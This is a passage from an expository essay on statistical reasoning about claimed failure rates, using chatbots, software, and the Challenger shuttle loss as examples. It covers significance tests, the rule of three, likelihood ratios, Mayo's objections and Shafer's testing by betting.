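If a claim of an exact rate is wrong, the true rate may be higher or lower, and no single rejection region is best against both possibilities. Genin notes that this is typical, so a tester must usually favour some alternatives over others. An upper bound such as "at most one per million hours" is false only if the true rate is higher, and for this part, rejecting after an early failure is the most powerful choice against every higher rate. Neyman's paradox is therefore much less of a problem for upper bounds, the most common kind of failure-rate claim.

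Neyman and Pearson also changed what a rejection means. They wanted rules that would limit how often people are wrong in the long run, and they didn't promise that any particular rejection would be correct. Their view was closer to the weak form of Cournot's principle than to the strong form.

Gillies objected that their method restricts the alternatives artificially. Suppose a service claims one failure per million uses and has ten failures in ten million uses, all of them consecutive. If the only alternatives considered are higher constant rates, the best test uses only the total number of failures. Ten is exactly the number expected under the claim, so the test does not reject it. But any engineer who saw the log would suspect a common cause. A test that allowed for bursts of failures would detect the pattern, but someone must think of bursts before choosing the test.

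This is a good argument for looking at data in more than one way. It doesn't show how to choose a rejection region without any alternative in mind, and the two engineers do need some way to choose. (Some statisticians go further than Neyman and Pearson and hold that an improbable result is no evidence against a claim unless a rival claim makes it more probable.)

### What a rejection can cost

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, examined rejection rules in 1970 as part of what he called methodological falsificationism, the view that scientists use decisions as well as logic to refute theories. He thought the Neyman–Pearson approach rested completely on this view.

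He pointed out that rejecting a theory in this way is different from disproving it. A rejected claim may still be true, so a person who discards it may replace a true theory with a false one. If 1,000 manufacturers make true claims and an inspector tests each at a 5% significance level, the inspector can expect to reject up to about 50 of them. A stricter level would prevent most of these rejections, but the inspector would then miss more false claims.

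Lakatos proposed that scientists shouldn't regard a theory as falsified until they have a better one. The new theory should explain the old one's successes and make new predictions, at least some of which tests confirm. The claim that a chatbot's failure rate is higher than the company said hardly meets this standard. The claim that the chatbot fails in very long conversations might meet it, because it would explain why tests with short conversations went well and it predicts that other long conversations will go wrong.

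Rubin (2025), in *The replication crisis is less of a "crisis" in Lakatos' philosophy*, applies the contrast between Popper and Lakatos to the many published findings that other researchers have unexpectedly failed to reproduce. Rubin suggests that adherence to Popper's approach may be partly responsible for the sense of crisis. Researchers who expect a theory to survive some anomalies have less reason for alarm at each one.

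Lakatos's standard suits scientists better than regulators. An aviation authority that sees far more failures than a manufacturer predicted may have to ground the aeroplanes before anyone has a theory of why they fail. It can reject the claimed rate when deciding whether people should fly, and leave the explanation until later.

### Which claims are falsifiable

Genin thinks any answer to the question of when data falsify a statistical hypothesis will be at least partly arbitrary. He separates this from the question of whether a hypothesis is falsifiable at all, quoting Redhead's remark that "Popper demands in science refutability, not refutation". He shows that this second question has a precise answer even though people disagree about cut-offs.

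By Genin's basic definition, a hypothesis is statistically falsifiable if, for any error limit above zero, however small, there is a testing method with these properties:

- If the hypothesis is true, the chance of rejecting it stays within the limit at every sample size.
- If the hypothesis is false, the chance of rejecting it approaches 100% as the sample grows.

A stricter definition adds that a larger sample should never make a correct rejection much less likely. Standard tests can violate this condition. Suppose the claim is "at most one failure in a million uses" and the significance level is 5%. If the true rate is the claimed maximum, the chance of at least one failure in 50,000 uses is 4.9%, so one failure is enough to reject the claim. In 60,000 uses the chance is 5.8%, so the tester needs two failures. If the true rate is instead ten in a million, the extra 10,000 uses reduce the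 chance of correctly rejecting the claim from 39% to 12%. Genin proves that tests can be designed to keep such drops arbitrarily small. One method is to fix a series of good sample sizes and ignore any extra trials until the next size is reached, so a tester with 60,000 uses would judge by the first 50,000.

His main result is that, under weak mathematical assumptions, the same hypotheses satisfy both the looser and stricter definitions. These hypotheses are the sets of probability distributions that are closed under a standard way of measuring closeness. A set is closed if it contains every distribution that a sequence of its members gets arbitrarily close to.

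Applied to independent trials with a constant failure rate, Genin's theorem oddly implies that "at most one in a million" is falsifiable but "less than one in a million" is not. Genin doesn't give this example himself. The first claim is falsifiable because it covers all rates from zero up to and including one in a million, which form a closed set. The second leaves out one in a million, so its set isn't closed. Rates of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 in a million and so on all belong to the set, but they get closer and closer to one in a million, which doesn't.

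For any fixed number of uses, a test's chance of rejecting the claim "the failure rate is less than one in a million" changes smoothly with the true rate. If that chance is at most 5% at every rate below one in a million, it is also at most 5% at exactly one in a million. The claim is false at that rate, but no sample is large enough to give the test a good chance of rejecting it.

"Less than one in a million" is statistically verifiable in Genin's sense, which means that its opposite, "at least one in a million", is falsifiable. If the claim is true, a large enough sample will very probably lead a tester to accept it, and the risk of accepting it when it is false stays within a chosen limit. Evidence can't refute the claim in the same sense. This differs from "this system never fails", which evidence can refute but can't establish, and in Genin's sense "at most one in a million" is like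 that too.

The choice between the two wordings makes almost no practical difference. They disagree only about a system whose failure rate is exactly one in a million, and nobody could identify such a system. It would take about 90 billion uses just to distinguish a rate of one in a million from a rate 1% lower, with a gap of three standard deviations between the expected counts. Testers can use the same test with the same cut-off for both claims on any sample they could actually collect.

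## How many trials it takes to reject a rate and to support one

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot fails at most once per million uses. A tester rejects the claim if a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would have at most a 5% chance of failing at least as many times in the test as this one did.

### When failures reject the bound

For a single failure, this means solving the formula for at least one failure for the number of trials. With a claimed maximum p and a significance level α,

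1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ α

n ≤ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p) ≈ α / p

If p is one in a million, one failure rejects the claim at the 5% level only if it occurs within about the first 51,000 uses, and at the 1% level only if it occurs within about the first 10,000. For any small p, these limits are roughly a twentieth and a hundredth of 1/p. If the claimed rate were one in a thousand, the failure would have to occur within the first 51 uses to reject it at the 5% level.

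If the tester decides in advance to run a million trials, rejecting the claim at the 5% level again requires four failures. If the claimed rate is correct, the chance of at least three failures is 8%, and the chance of at least four is 2%. Rejecting the claim at the 1% level requires five failures.

A test of this size misses many false claims. If the chatbot really fails twice per million uses, the chance of four or more failures is only 14%. That chance rises to 73% at five per million and 99% at ten. So a tester who does not reject the claim has not shown that it is true.

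### When a record supports the bound

To support the claim, the tester asks how probable so few failures would be if the claim were false. Suppose there are no failures in n trials. At a rate of p the probability of this is (1 − p)^n, and at any higher rate it is lower still. Setting it to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

About 3 million uses without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After 100 operations without a particular disaster, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is at most about 3%.

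Here, 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. This doesn't make the claim 95% probable, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

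If one failure occurs, the tester needs the probability of one failure or none, which is about e^(−np) × (1 + np). It falls to 5% when np is 4.74, so the claim needs 4.74 million uses instead of 3 million. The thresholds for a bound of one in a million are these:

| Failures | Reject at 5% within | Reject at 1% within | Support at 95% from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | 3.00 million |
| 1 | 51,000 | 10,000 | 4.74 million |
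| 2 | 355,000 | 149,000 | 6.30 million |
| 3 | 818,000 | 436,000 | 7.75 million |
| 4 | 1.37 million | 823,000 | 9.15 million |

A failure can require more extra testing than this if the goal is different. Salako and Muhammad give figures for safety software that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear plant's protection system. The assessor wants a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure, 9,229 in total with one failure, or 13,855 with two. The first failure doubles the requirement because this assessor's average estimate of the failure rate is roughly the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of demands. In one of their examples with only rough starting beliefs, the most cautious assessor needs 46,861 demands with no failures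 and 52,320 with one.

The thresholds in the table also assume that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester plans 3 million uses, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.74 million in the hope of seeing no more. If the true rate is just above one in a million, the chance of wrongly supporting the claim rises to 7.6%. Repeated checks also raise the chance of wrongly rejecting a claim. A tester who checks the 5% column after every failure has about a 13% chance of rejecting a true rate of one in a million within the first 1.37 million uses.

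Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. It applies to a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next session with an AI system will produce a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. For each possible value of that probability, the method imagines a gambler who bets that the true value is lower. The gambler's money grows a little after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks when one appears. If the money grows large enough, the tester can rule that value out. On records of real coding agents, this method gave tighter bounds than a standard method that is valid for only one check.

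### How far the asymmetry reverses

Evidence can refute "this system never fails" but not prove it. By Genin's theorem, the opposite holds for "less than one in a million". In practice the reversal is only partial, as the table shows. One failure in fewer than 51,000 uses rejects the bound at the 5% level, and one failure in more than 4.74 million supports it. Between those numbers, a single failure does neither. One failure in 5 million uses therefore refutes "this chatbot never fails" but supports "it fails at most once per million uses".

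Whether a claimed rate should be rejected or supported also depends on which cases are tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) requires testers of AI systems to choose cases in proportion to how often each kind of input occurs in use.

An early failure is still strong evidence against a low claimed rate. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of a failure in the first 100 uses is one in 10,000, so a tester who sees one that soon, in trials chosen beforehand, has good reason to reject the claim. A run without failures may give the claim little support. By the rule of three, 100,000 uses without a failure support only an upper bound of 30 failures per million uses.

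Most single failures fall between rejecting a claimed rate and supporting it. After one failure in exactly a million uses, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million. As *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* explains, the lower limit is the rate at which one or more failures would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which one failure or none would have that probability. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one, so the record is compatible with a system ten times better than one in a million and with one five times worse. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that intervals calculated this way contain the true value more than 95% of the time, so they are slightly wider than their name suggests.

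Too few failures also count against a claim of an exact rate. If a chatbot fails on exactly one use in a million, the chance of no failures in 5 million uses is 0.7%. A tester who allows 2.5% for error in each direction would reject the exact rate after 3.7 million uses without a failure. If one failure had occurred in the 5 million, the tester would have kept the claim, since the chance of one failure or none is 4%, which is above 2.5%. The failure-free record that rejects "exactly one in a million" also supports "at most one in a million", because it is evidence that the system fails less often than the company said.

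### The loss of Challenger

In January 1986, NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimate and management gave the lower one. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

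The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 1 in 4,000 at management's figure and 22% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. A single loss in the first 5,100 flights would have been enough to reject management's figure at the 5% level. The loss might have been less surprising if someone had picked the shuttle out of thousands of similar programmes because it had crashed, but nobody had.

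The loss was much less informative about what the true risk was. One loss in 25 flights gives a 95% confidence interval from about one in 1,000 to one in five. (NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after two losses in 135 flights, or about one in 68.)

The 24 successful flights before Challenger barely supported management's figure of 1 in 100,000. They showed with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 12% per flight. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes would have been 79%. Supporting management's figure with the same confidence from successful flights alone would have taken about 300,000 flights, or 820 years of daily launches. Officials repeatedly treated earlier successes as evidence that it was safe to accept the same risk again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

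Feynman had reason to doubt the figure even without the crash. He argued that if the risk were really so low, the flights should have gone almost perfectly, whereas a higher risk would cause faults and near failures before it caused a disaster. Earlier shuttle flights had plenty of both. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the solid-fuel boosters, and some of the gas had leaked past them. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion meant the design had already failed, just as a crack a third of the way through a beam would in a new bridge.

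Of nearly 2,900 flights of other solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably unachievable. A shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

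The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission lasted about 500 seconds, so this meant a risk of about one in 500 per engine per mission. Management put the engine risk at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

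Feynman estimated that the chance of losing a shuttle was "of the order of a percent", and most of the evidence for this came from these other records rather than from the crash.

### Rates too low to test

It takes very few failures to refute an extremely low rate, but the failure-free record needed to support one soon becomes too long to collect as the rate falls. By the rule of three, supporting the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aeroplane.

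Two papers published in 1993 made this argument about software. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. On their way of representing that ignorance,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so the observer can give the program only an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. To give it an even chance of running another billion hours, the observer must have watched it run for a billion. An observer who has only 1,000 hours for testing, and wants to give the program an even chance of lasting a million, essentially has to start the test already believing that it will.

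In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs brought one program's failure probability down to about 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 bugs removed to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining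 ones may hardly ever do so. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take the majority output. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A tester can't easily show that other versions are independent, either. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times the rate that independence would imply. A century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

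Butler and Finelli's argument depends on how often a system receives inputs and how quickly testers can run them. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to about 16 months. They thought few life-critical systems would receive inputs so rarely and be so quick to test.

Since then, faster computers have made long tests easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testers could now simulate very extensive use. But the results depend on whether the test itself can be trusted, including the program that checks the answers. If the checker can't recognise a kind of failure, a billion passes are no evidence of how often it happens. Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held, and complained that requirements were getting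 stricter without a matching improvement in testing. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

Some engineers took the 1993 argument as a reason to give up failure probabilities for software, because nobody could demonstrate them. Others used it to defend aviation's existing practice of certifying software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what a tester can show depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014) similarly argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

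Good evidence from outside the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. In one calculation for driverless cars by Zhao, Robu and colleagues, strong prior confidence in the design cut the failure-free distance needed to about a quarter of the standard figure, but weak confidence raised it by nearly three-quarters. However, Salako and Muhammad say that ultra-high reliability is often infeasible to demonstrate, and that a cautious assessor would need starting beliefs that strongly influence the result.

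A perfect record can even reduce confidence in a system if the trials may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor who starts without enough confidence will eventually become less sure that the system is reliable enough as successes accumulate. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a bad system either works throughout a test or fails throughout it. Its chance of a perfect record is the same however long the test lasts, while a good system with rare, independent failures is less likely to have a perfect record the longer the test lasts. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, an assessor would therefore have more confidence in a system that had failed a few times than in one that had never failed.

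## Why an improbable result is not by itself evidence against a claim

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that an improbable result counts against a claim only if some other claim makes the result more probable. Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot fails at most once per million uses. If that is true, the chance of a failure in the first 10,000 uses is at most about 1%, and many testers would reject the claim after seeing one. They would reason that a true claim would almost certainly rule out a failure this early, so the claim is almost certainly false. Sober argues that this reasoning, which resembles modus tollens with "improbable" in place of "impossible", is a mistake.

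### Modus tollens with probabilities

Some rules of logic still work when certainty is replaced with probability. One is modus ponens, the step from "if X, then Y" and "X" to "Y". Suppose a chatbot answers 99.9999% of messages correctly. If somebody sends it a message and nothing else is known about that message, the answer will very probably be correct.

Modus tollens doesn't carry over to probabilities, so a claim isn't probably false just because something it made improbable has happened. For example, if you draw a card at random from a normal deck, the chance of getting the seven of hearts is only 1 in 52. Drawing it doesn't show that the deck is probably abnormal, since every other card was just as improbable.

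Good theories often give tiny probabilities to what actually happens. Sober's example is a roulette wheel that lands on double zero 100 times in 3,800 spins. The chance of double zero is 1 in 38 per spin, so 100 is exactly the expected number, yet the probability of that particular sequence of results is about 10^−201. Still, the smaller the probability, the more tempting it is to reject the theory. Sober cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who proposed rejecting any theory of the origin of life that gave life on Earth a chance of less than one in 100 billion billion, roughly the number of planets in the universe.

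Sober also shows that the argument becomes valid if the result was, beforehand, at least as probable as the claim. The seven of hearts doesn't meet this condition, because most people are far more than 1/52 sure that an ordinary-looking deck is normal. Checking the condition requires knowing how probable the result would be if the claim were false, a probability that the simple argument leaves out.

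The psychologist Jacob Cohen criticized the same inference in 1994 with a parody: if a person is American, that person is probably not a member of Congress; this person is a member of Congress, so this person is probably not American. The first premise is true, since Congress has 535 voting members in a country of about 340 million people, or about 1.6 per million. But only Americans can be members, so the improbable observation proves that the person is American.

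Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, replies that Cohen put the uncertainty in the wrong premise. In Widaman's version, the first premise, that every member of Congress is American, is certain, and only the observation is uncertain. A person's passport looks forged, so that person is probably not American and therefore probably not a member of Congress.

This is reasonable for universal claims such as "this chatbot never fails", where the only doubt is whether a reported failure is genuine. But it doesn't help with a failure-rate claim, where the first premise is the uncertain one.

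Widaman accepts that a statistical test gives no probability for the hypothesis itself, but thinks it is logical to reject a hypothesis that makes the data very improbable "in favor of an alternative hypothesis". Including an alternative makes his disagreement with Sober much smaller. Others have given up on ordinary modus tollens here. Booth and Paillusson (2021), in *A fuzzy take on the logical issues of statistical hypothesis testing*, call the usual argument unsound and rebuild it in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024) attributes the force of significance tests to the assumption that improbable events normally don't happen, which is close to Cournot's principle.

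### Royall's two urns

Sober argues that an improbable result not only fails to show that a claim is probably false, but need not count against the claim at all. He uses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. You own two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other, only 0.0001% are. Your valet brings you one of them, you don't know which, and you draw a single ball, which is white. That result is improbable even if you have the 2% urn, but it is 20,000 times more probable from that urn than from the other, so it strongly supports the hypothesis that 2% of the balls are white.

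Suppose a chatbot's failure rate is either one in a million or one in a billion, and it fails on the next message. That failure was very improbable either way, but it was 1,000 times more probable at one in a million, so it supports that rate. If the alternative were one in 10,000 instead of one in a billion, the same failure would be 100 times more probable at that rate than at one in a million, so it would count against one in a million.

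Sober concludes that evidence always favours one hypothesis over another. (He makes an exception for hypotheses that rule out an observation completely, so a failure refutes "this chatbot never fails" without any rival.) Royall and Sober both use a rule that the philosopher Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in 1965:

- An observation favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable under A than under B.
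- The ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly it does so.

Royall called a likelihood ratio above 8 fairly strong evidence and used 32 as the benchmark for strong evidence, according to *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009).

Sober was arguing against the intelligent design movement, which claims that evolution makes organs such as the eye too improbable. Even if evolution did make them improbable, he says, this would not be evidence for a designer unless someone could say how probable the eye's features would be if a designer had made it, and nobody can. Critics of a claimed failure rate have an easier task, because any higher rate is a rival hypothesis that gives a definite probability of failure. So a company can't use Sober's argument to dismiss a failure, but it can ask its critics which higher rate they have in mind and whether that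 rate also fits the successes.

### The ratio for one failure in n trials

Let p be the claimed rate and q the rival rate. If n independent trials contain one failure, the likelihood ratio of the rival to the claim is

(q / p) × ((1 − q) / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

The first factor comes from the failure and the second from the n − 1 successes. A ratio above 1 favours the rival, and a ratio below 1 favours the claim. The ratio is the same whether the tester uses the exact record or only the number of failures. The single failure could have fallen in any of n places, so using only the number multiplies both probabilities by n, which cancels.

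Suppose the claimed failure rate is one in a million and a rival estimate is one in 10,000. A failure is evidence against the claim because it is 100 times as likely under the rival estimate. Each success is evidence for the claim, but only weakly, because it is about 1.0001 times as likely under the claimed rate.

| Trials, including one failure | Successes alone | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100 to 1 against the claim |
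| 1,000 | 1.1 to 1 for the claim | 91 to 1 against |
| 10,000 | 2.7 to 1 for | 37 to 1 against |
| 46,500 | 100 to 1 for | even |
| 100,000 | 20,000 to 1 for | 200 to 1 for |
| 1,000,000 | 10^43 to 1 for | 10^41 to 1 for |

By Royall's benchmarks, the record is strong evidence against the claim up to about 11,500 trials, and strong evidence for it from about 81,500.

In the last row, the chatbot's low rate of failure supports the claim, although the failure itself still counts against it. A million successes without a failure would have favoured the claim by about 10^43 to 1, and the failure reduced that ratio by a factor of 100. A critic who says the failure is evidence against the claim and a company that says its record supports the claim can both be right, provided they are comparing the same two rates.

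The record in that row also overwhelmingly supports the claim only when the alternative is one in 10,000. It favours the claimed rate of one in a million over two in a million by just 1.4 to 1. It favours the claim over one in a billion by about 370 to 1, but in that comparison the failure supports the claim and the successes count slightly against it.

The likelihood ratio and a significance test can lead to different conclusions. One failure in 50,000 uses is enough to reject a claimed rate of one in a million at the 5% level, but it favours that rate over one in 10,000 by 1.4 to 1. The same result favours the best-fitting constant rate, one in 50,000, over the claim by about 7.7 to 1. That is still slightly short of what Royall would call fairly strong evidence, so a result that is only just significant at the 5% level is weaker evidence than it may sound.

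Royall's law has a serious limitation for upper bounds, because "at most one in a million" covers many rates. After one failure in 10,000 uses, a rate of one in 10,000 is better supported than one in a million, but one in 100 is much less supported than either, since it would have produced about 100 failures. The record doesn't favour every rate above the bound over every rate below it, so the law doesn't determine whether the record supports the claim overall. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* proposes an extension to such claims. It also cites the statistician Jeffrey Blume, who thought it was enough to graph the likelihoods so that readers could compare any two rates.

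### Rivals chosen after the failure

A critic who chooses a rival hypothesis after seeing the failure has an unfair advantage. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes this her main objection to the law of likelihood in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018). She quotes the statistician George Barnard, who pointed out that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

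Suppose the chatbot fails on its 7,412th use. A critic could propose that it was bound to fail on that use and no other. The record has a probability of 100% under this hypothesis and about one in a million under the claimed rate, so by the law of likelihood it favours the critic's hypothesis by about a million to one. The critic could have proposed a matching hypothesis whichever use had failed.

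Royall accepted this consequence and gave his own example. If you turn over the top card of an ordinary-looking deck and see the ace of diamonds, the card supports the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the deck is normal by 52 to 1. Royall distinguished this evidence from belief: the card is evidence for the trick deck, but most people thought a trick deck so unlikely beforehand that they still shouldn't believe in it.

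Mayo finds this inadequate because people are good at inventing explanations after the event and then believing them, so prior beliefs offer little protection. She also thinks a hypothesis deserves more credit if someone stated it before seeing the data, and argues that prior belief can't represent this difference because the hypothesis is the same in both cases. Her earlier blog post, *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), made the more basic complaint that learning one hypothesis is less likely than another doesn't tell us whether we have good evidence against either.

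In *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon' or 'determinist' hypothesis* (2015), the pharmacologist Michael Lew defends the law more narrowly, arguing that it applies only to comparisons between values of a quantity within one statistical model. In a model with a constant failure rate, "bound to fail on use 7,412" isn't a possible value of the rate, so the law doesn't apply to it.

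Considering only possible values of the failure rate rules out the strangest rival hypotheses, but a critic can still choose among the rest after seeing the result. If the very first use fails, the critic can propose that the chatbot always fails, which makes that result a million times as probable as a rate of one in a million does. If the first failure comes on the 10,000th use, the critic can choose the best-fitting rate, one in 10,000, which makes the result about 37 times as probable as the claimed rate does.

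Mayo also objects that the law ignores how testers decide when to stop. If one tester planned 10,000 uses and another kept going until the record looked bad, they get the same ratio as long as their records match. She illustrates the danger with significance tests. If researchers test a true hypothesis at the 5% level after every observation, they have a 32% chance of wrongly rejecting it within 50 observations, and if they never stop, they are certain to reject it eventually. Defenders of the law reply that a tester's private intentions can't change what the data show.

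The law accounts for how someone selected the trials, as long as the probabilities include the selection. Suppose a critic searches a billion messages and presents a stretch of 1,000 that contains one failure. If the stretch were an ordinary sample, it would favour a failure rate of one in 10,000 over one in a million by 91 to 1. But the critic was practically certain to find such a stretch at either rate, so finding one is hardly evidence for either.

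Hacking himself had abandoned the law by 1972. One of his reasons involved estimating how many tanks an enemy has made from the serial number of a captured one. If the tanks are numbered from 1 and the only one captured is number 2,176, the best-supported hypothesis under the law is that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks, which the law favours over 3,000 by about 1.4 to 1. Hacking saw no reason to think that a ratio of 1.4 meant the same amount of support in an unrelated problem, such as measuring a width. That makes fixed benchmarks for the ratio, such as 8 and 32, harder to defend.

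Mayo concedes that the law gives good protection in one case, where the tester compares just two hypotheses and fixes both in advance. If the claim is true, the chance of ever getting a ratio of r or more against it is at most 1/r, or 5% for a ratio of 20.

### Testing by betting

Shafer (2021) bases a method on this guarantee in *Testing by betting*. The tester treats a claim about probabilities as an offer to sell bets at the prices those probabilities imply, and tries to make money by buying them. The money can be imaginary, but the tester must choose each bet before seeing the result and can't add more money later. The betting score is the factor by which the tester has multiplied the original stake.

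If a company claims a failure rate of one in a million, a fair bet on failure pays a million times the stake. Suppose a tester suspects that the rate is one in 10,000. The tester starts with one dollar and, before each use, bets a ten-thousandth of the money on failure and the rest on success. A failure multiplies the money by 100. A success reduces it by about 0.01%, because the tester loses the bet on failure and wins only a tiny amount on the rest.

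After n uses with one failure, the tester's money in dollars equals the likelihood ratio from the formula. Conversely, Shafer shows that any bet at these prices implies a rival hypothesis, even if the bettor never thought of one. He suggests that a score of 5 may deserve attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the tester's money stays at $1 on average. It can't often grow to $20, because that would raise the average above $1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that the chance of it ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, even in an endless test. The tester can therefore check the money after every use and stop at any time. Reaching $20 counts against the claim even if the rival is also wrong, for example because the true rate is one in 1,000.

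If the rival failure rate is one in 10,000, a single failure gives a score of 20 or more only if it falls within about the first 16,000 uses. The ordinary 5% test rejects the claim if the failure falls within about the first 51,000. That test is also a bet, as Shafer points out, but an all-or-nothing one. The tester puts the whole dollar on a failure in the first 51,000 uses and ends up with either about $20 or nothing.

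The tester who bets a little on each use gets less for a late failure but has money left to keep betting. If the first failure comes on use 30,000, the score is about 5, and a second failure on use 40,000 raises it to about 190.

The tester can read the score at any time but can't go back and report an earlier, higher score. Suppose the chatbot fails on use 10,000, which takes the score to 37. A tester who stops there can report 37. If the tester continues for another 20,000 uses and sees no more failures, the score falls to 5, and the tester must report 5. Shafer (2023) writes in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, "You do not have the money if you kept betting and lost it." He does allow the tester to report the earlier peak as a p-value (the kind of probability used in significance tests) of 1/37, or about 2.7%, but he counts this as weaker evidence than a betting score of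 37.

Betting in advance also deals with Royall's trick decks. Someone who bet a dollar on the ace of diamonds before the draw and won would have $52 and some reason to suspect the deck. Someone who wanted to be sure of backing the right card would have to split the dollar evenly among all 52 cards, and would get exactly one dollar back. Similarly, a critic who wants to be sure of naming the one use in a million that will fail must spread the money over a million bets. If exactly one use fails, the critic finishes with a score of only about 2.7.

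A user who posts a picture of a chatbot's failure has no betting score, because nobody bet before it happened. But if the picture suggests that the chatbot often fails in long conversations, other people can bet that it will fail in new ones.

A very low score suggests that the claim predicted the results better than the rival did, but it doesn't prove the claim, because the tester may have chosen a poor rival. In that case, Shafer advises trying a different bet next time. One failure in a million uses would ruin a tester who had bet on a rate of one in 10,000, but one who had bet on two in a million would still have 74 cents of the original dollar.

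In a 2026 restatement, Shafer declined to set a single score at which a claim is discredited. He thought the threshold should depend partly on the reputations of those involved, and that cautious betting by experts over many rounds was more persuasive than a careless bet that happened to win. In his version of Cournot's principle for claims that survive, people may predict that a forecaster who has consistently withstood a certain betting strategy will withstand a similar one in future. Shafer called this a type of philosophical induction, because it assumes that the future will be like the past.

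## What one failure shows under severe testing

Mayo, who criticised the law of likelihood for favouring hypotheses fitted to the result afterwards, has her own account of when evidence refutes a claim about probability. Under the minimum requirement in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), a claim hasn't passed a severe test if people keep it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it.

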